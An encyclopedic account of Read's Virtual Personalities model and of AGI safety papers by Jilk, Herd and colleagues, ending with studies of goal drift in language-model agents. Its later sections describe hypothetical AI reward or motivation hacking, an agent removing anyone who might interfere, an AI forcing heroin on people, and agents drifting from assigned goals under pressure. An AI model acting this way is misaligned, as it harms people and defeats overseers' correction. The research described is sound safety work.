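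The trial gives good evidence that the game reduced shame, because the men were randomly assigned to play it or not. The evidence that it reduced the risk of HIV is weaker, because the men whose shame fell most were not chosen at random and may have differed from the rest in other ways. The trial also did not test the Virtual Personalities model, since a game can help people whether or not their motives work as the model proposes.

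### How far the simulations test the theory

Recovering the Big Five is less impressive than it sounds, because this work has the same fitting problem as Read's models of judgement. Read and his colleagues chose the motives, trained the network to link each one to a cluster of behaviours, and expected the factor analysis to match the structure they had built in. Different clusters would probably have produced different traits. Variation within one person is also easy to produce, since much simpler models do it as long as desires build up and actions satisfy them.

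Jeffrey Gray's reinforcement sensitivity theory, which influenced Read and Miller, originally had a single system for responding to punishment. Its later version offers a rival account of avoidance. It separates fear, which makes people flee, fight or freeze, from anxiety, which arises when goals conflict and makes people approach a threat cautiously. Philip Corr, Colin DeYoung and Neil McNaughton suggested in 2013 that higher levels of serotonin may reduce some aspects of neuroticism while increasing others. The Virtual Personalities model has one avoidance system with one overall sensitivity, so it would need another part to reproduce both effects.

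Read and his colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. USC Dornsife's page describes running a model as a plausibility test or existence proof for a theory. In 2018 they called their work "plausible computational models" and said the next step was to predict the behaviour of individuals and check whether the predictions were right. They also warned that using a brain-inspired framework does not by itself justify claims about how the brain is organised. Brain scanners are too imprecise to follow a signal through the circuits the model describes, and people cannot carry them around in everyday life.

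Their proposed solution draws on the health research, in which they had already scanned the brains of men playing a virtual dating game designed to resemble situations the men faced in real life. They planned to model each man's choices, then compare the model's predictions with his actual behavior and brain responses. This would be a much stronger test than recovering the Big Five, because the results could show that the model was wrong.

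Another possible test comes from research on learning. People who have learned to press a button for popcorn press it more when they see a cue for popcorn, but also when they see a cue for cashew nuts. Read and his colleagues suspect that one reward can make people keener on rewards in general. If so, a cue for enjoyable company might also make people more interested in new experiences, which would help explain why extraversion and openness tend to go together. The 2018 model did not include this effect, but experimenters could look for it directly.

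In *Virtual personalities and neural networks* (2021), Miller, Read and colleagues present the model as a continuation of their early work on traits and goals. Read and Miller returned to the subject in "Behavioral regulation relies on interacting forces and predictive models" (2023). Virtual Personalities already included interacting forces, in the form of motives that compete to control behaviour. The 2018 version also made simple predictions, using learned cues to the rewards and threats a situation was likely to bring. By December 2023, Read's group was building related models of depression and anxiety, which it classes as pathologies of motivation.

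## The papers on AGI safety, 2015 to the present

Read probably came to AI safety through Randall O'Reilly, whose Leabra framework Read's group uses for its personality models. From January 2015 to December 2018, Read, Lynn Miller, John Monterosso and O'Reilly shared a grant of $1,804,304 from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences. They wanted to model how the brain makes risky decisions and hoped to find better ways to reduce risky decision-making. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the 2018 article on the Virtual Personalities model among the grant's results.

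David Jilk and Seth Herd, who wrote the safety papers with Read, had also worked with O'Reilly. Jilk published with him in 2008 on SAL, which joins Leabra to ACT-R, John Anderson's model of human thought. Herd co-wrote a 2016 chapter on Leabra.

Herd, then at the University of Colorado, also had his own safety project. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended it for $98,400 in funding. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (2016), Herd wanted to know whether an AI with brain-style motives would stay safe as it learned, and he spent part of the first year discussing the question with Jilk. The underlying model came from other work on the neural basis of human decisions. That description would fit the grant Read shared with O'Reilly, but Kumar does not mention Read. None of the four seems to have explained publicly how they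 came to write together, so the link through O'Reilly is an inference.

### When human psychology is a guide

People who write about AI risk often warn against anthropomorphism, the assumption that a machine will think and feel as people do. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) accepted this warning for most designs but not for neuromorphic AGI. If engineers build a system by imitating the essential computations of human cognition, research on people is evidence about how the system will behave. For instance, designers who give a machine something like the human need for company can look up what people do when they are lonely or rejected. There is no comparable body of research on a mind designed from scratch.

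*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, identifies two uses for this knowledge in the 2017 paper. Developers could anticipate dangers from what they know of human drives and plan a better training programme for the system.

The argument is weaker for AI systems that imitate the brain less closely, because human psychology is then a poorer guide to their behaviour. In a note, Jilk and his colleagues counted Google DeepMind's deep learning methods as neuromorphic, although such networks borrow only loosely from the brain and need not have any human drives.

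Their main proposal was that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing cognitive abilities and could also steer a system towards outcomes that are good for people. Their sources included John Bowlby on attachment, Lev Vygotsky on language and thought, and a study of newborn babies' preference for faces. A baby who likes looking at faces spends more time with the people who can teach it to speak. A machine with a similar drive might also learn from people, and might come to value them.

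This is close to Read's own subject. He had studied attachment in couples, and the Virtual Personalities model includes motives to find companionship and avoid rejection. But the paper cites none of his publications, and the published record doesn't show who contributed which idea.

Wanting human company is also different from wanting people to do well. Dominance is among the social motives in Read's model, and the 2017 paper cites work by Phillip Shaver and others on power and aggression. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) raises the same difficulty about detailed simulations of the brain, which could inherit aggression and a desire for power along with kinder motives. A designer would have to choose which drives to copy, and may not be able to separate them completely.

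### Whether anyone can prove an AGI safe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had ranked the neuromorphic route to AGI as the least safe of three. He thought a neuromorphic AGI would be messier than one built from first principles, and so harder to give chosen values. He also thought it would lack the compassion and other safeguards that a faithful emulation of one person's brain might preserve. Jilk and his colleagues replied that proving anything about the behaviour of any AGI will probably be hard, so the rival designs have less of an advantage than they seem to.

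Jilk (2016) had already formalised this point in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He treated an agent as a rule that determines its next action from its history, meaning everything it has perceived and done so far. A standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories, which he called Good. He assumed that some histories are not Good, and that an agent with a Good history always has some way to keep it Good. Verifying an agent means showing that it always keeps its history Good.

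Under these assumptions, at least one possible agent meets the standard and at least one fails it, so Rice's theorem (1953) applies. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Therefore, no general automatic test can separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

Jilk allowed that an agent that never does anything is easy to prove safe, and that engineers might prove other agents safe one at a time. But they would have to repeat the proof whenever they changed the code, and for a system that learns, the proof would have to cover every sequence of experiences it could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, had pointed to microprocessors as complex products that engineers do verify. Jilk answered that microprocessor designers start from a stable specification, which nobody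 has for general intelligence.

He also considered a filter that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that break the rules. Engineers could verify the filter once and leave it unchanged while the agent learned. But if the agent proposes to build a successor, the filter would have to predict the successor's behaviour, which brings back the original problem. Requiring every successor to carry the same filter might help, but it would limit what the agent can build. Rules about actions also do not guarantee good results in the physical world, where neither the agent nor its designers can foresee all the consequences.

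Rice's theorem supports the case for neuromorphic AGI less than the practical argument about learning does, because the theorem applies to all software, including programs that people have proved correct. The difficulty of proving anything about a system that keeps learning is a more serious obstacle, and neuromorphic AGI would face it too. Even if nobody can prove any AGI safe, one design may still be easier to test or predict than another. Everitt, Lea and Hutter left open whether people would ever have more reason to trust formal work than a system modelled on the brain.

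### Four ways for goals to change

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues asked what happens if an AGI starts out with good goals. They described four ways in which learning or deliberate change could alter the goals a system effectively pursues. The chapter appeared in a collection on AI safety edited by Roman Yampolskiy.

The simplest problem is motivation drift, where the agent comes to want different things. This often happens in people, because whatever predicts a reward tends to become rewarding itself. Someone may first want money for food and comfort, and later want it for its own sake. This makes people flexible, but Herd and his co-authors did not want an AGI to change its aims as unpredictably as people do. The obvious remedy is to fix the AGI's goals in advance and not let anything else become a goal.

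Fixed goals are vulnerable to representation drift, in which the goal stays the same but its meaning shifts as the agent's understanding of the world changes. The chapter's everyday example is a person who decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection as other pets. In a more worrying case, an AGI that must make people happy might begin in conventional ways and then, as it learns more, conclude that forcing heroin on them would work better. Telling it to check with a person before doing anything they might dislike helps only partly, since it can reinterpret that instruction too. Outsiders could also exploit a rigid definition of whom to obey.

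People seem to have some protection against this. A Christian who loses their faith will often go on helping the poor, even though their original reason was religious. Herd and his colleagues proposed that helping the poor has acquired a value of its own through its long association with a more central goal. This is the same process that causes motivation drift. Richard Loosemore had similarly argued that a system with very many motives would be stable, because a change in one concept would hardly affect the whole system.

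The remaining two kinds of change are deliberate. In motivation hacking, an agent edits its own motives so that they are easier to satisfy. The chapter compares this to an implant that gives lasting ecstasy, switches off long enough for its owner to eat, and has no other drawbacks. Whether to accept depends on how one decides. In an invented example, an agent built to clean rivers expects 100 units of reward from its work and 10,000 from rewriting its reward system. If it chooses whatever brings the most future reward, it will rewrite the system. If it instead judges each future by its present goal, it will score the rewrite at zero, because the rivers would stay dirty, and carry on cleaning. An agent that did hack itself could still be dangerous, because it would have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

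Herd, Read and their co-authors were not fully convinced that judging futures by present goals was a solution. The agent would have to predict in detail the results of each action, and perhaps of each line of thought, which takes a lot of computing. People appear to reason this way for only some decisions and otherwise rely on quick estimates from past rewards. In the chapter, the researchers suggested a compromise in which the agent uses quick estimates to steer its thinking and full predictions to choose its actions.

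In representation hacking, an agent changes its picture of the world rather than its motives. An agent that values rabbits might simulate them, which is much easier than looking after real ones. To prevent this, designers would have to define the goal so that no simulation could satisfy it. A system that forms goals by association would be especially vulnerable, because a good simulation resembles the real thing in most respects.

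The measures against one risk therefore tend to make another worse, as the chapter's comparison of two designs brings out.

| Risk | Human-like motivation | Fixed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Remains | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much reduced | Potentially catastrophic |
| Motivation hacking | Remains | Reduced, at a high computing cost |
| Representation hacking | Remains | Reduced, if the goals exclude simulations |

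The four authors did not settle the dilemma, and asked for more specific designs to compare. They leaned towards human-like motivation on practical grounds, since the brain is the only working example of general intelligence to copy. They also thought that most people, given almost unlimited power, would probably use it to make others better off. The chapter offers no experiment or simulation to support these views. Its most useful contribution is the link between the two kinds of drift, because it shows a drawback of fixed goals that a designer worried only about motivation drift would miss.

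### The authors diverge

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Herd wrote that he still endorsed much of the 2017 paper's logic but no longer its "rather optimistic conclusions". He had only half endorsed them at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. The paper's optimism is therefore a poor guide to what Read or any other co-author believed.

Herd gave two reasons in the comments below the post. An AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, people behave well partly because of the society around them, and society would not constrain an AGI in the same way. He pointed out that ordinary people have taken part in atrocities, some because they persuaded themselves that the victims deserved it and others because they feared for their families. If he is right, the chapter was too confident about what most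 people would do with unlimited power.

Herd still finds it useful to compare AGI with people, partly because people are dangerous. They pursue goals, deceive one another and act unpredictably. He hopes that human-like AI agents will lead the public to expect the same of AGI.

Jilk took a bolder position in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a later entry for a prize on the future of AI. He wanted developers to make AGI human-like throughout and raise it much as parents raise a child. He favoured "the devil you know" because he thought researchers had given up on proof. He also regarded a single fixed goal as a warning sign, since people with one overriding aim can resemble sociopaths. He conceded that nobody could choose a human-like AGI's adult goals, but said one of them might be to preserve humanity.

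He argued for taking that chance because people face other dangers. He cited Martin Hellman's estimate that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, which adds up to about 54% by 2100. A well-disposed AGI might prevent it, although Jilk admitted that he didn't know how and that people would lose some control over their own affairs. One commenter objected that a mind very close to a human one could still be paranoid or deluded, so a small error in the copying might be disastrous. Jilk said that Herd had influenced his ideas but disagreed with him on many points. Neither Read nor O'Reilly seems to have said publicly whether they still hold the 2017 view.

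### Social drives as an engineering problem

In reply to Jilk's proposal, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, said the next step should be to work out how human social instincts operate in enough detail to code them. His online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in 2026, still treats this as an open problem. Its closing post divides the problem into two questions: how the brain learns from reward, and what exactly it finds rewarding. Byrnes expects part of the answer to lie in fairly simple circuits that evolution built into the brain.

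He also rejects the idea that a loving upbringing would be enough. Children already have social instincts when they learn from their families, and a machine without those instincts might learn something quite different from the same treatment. This is a problem for Jilk's proposal and for any version of the 2017 argument that relies mainly on training.

Byrnes's work also shows how far a psychologist's list of motives is from a design for a machine. He doubts, for example, that genes could make people want social status as such, because "status" is too abstract for a simple inherited mechanism to recognise. The drive would have to start from something more basic and develop through learning. Read's taxonomy records which motives people think are alike, and his simulations assign each motive its own unit or group of units. Neither explains how a brain or a machine would recognise companionship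 or rejection.

### Language models and goal drift

The most general AI systems today are language models, which learn from human text and aren't designed to reproduce the brain's motives. Their success fits the suggestion Herd and his colleagues made in 2018 that general thought might rest on the same kinds of learning as perception, but not the expectation that a neuromorphic design might arrive first. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes these models as evidence that a system can gain new abilities by imitating human behaviour. They can therefore write like people without sharing the mechanisms that made human psychology a guide in the 2017 paper. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) continues the older line of thought, arguing that knowledge of human and animal intelligence should do more to shape what people expect of AGI.

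Researchers can now measure how well language model agents keep to their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pushed them towards the opposite goal without ordering them to change. The main drift score is how much less of its budget an agent puts into the right stocks than in a run without pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

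When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents seeking profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents seeking lower emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. Firmer instructions reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some extent.

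Another of their tests comes closer to the 2018 chapter. The agents first pursued one goal, such as profit, as a temporary step towards another, such as lower emissions, and then had to switch back. The longer they had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted. The drift resembles that of a person who begins to want money for its own sake, though it probably has a different cause. The agents were not retrained during the test, and Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents were increasingly copying patterns from earlier in the session. In the chapter, by contrast, motivation drift comes from lasting changes in what the agent finds rewarding.

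*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tried the trading task on newer models, most of them from 2025. Under the original kind of pressure, these hardly drifted over 30 steps. But many strayed from their goal when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already strayed. In the hardest version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to the right goal within ten steps. The others usually bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues also warn that less drift is not always safer, because an agent that holds firmly to its goals may be harder to correct.

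A single score can also hide different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal disappears from the agent's later working text, from binding drift, in which the goal remains but the agent no longer connects it to the object it concerns. This resembles the chapter's distinction between a change in what an agent wants and a change in what its goal means. But an agent with binding drift has lost track of something it was given, whereas the AGI that turns to heroin has followed its goal to a new conclusion. Reminding the agent of the object might fix binding drift, but a reminder would not change the AGI's conclusion about happiness.
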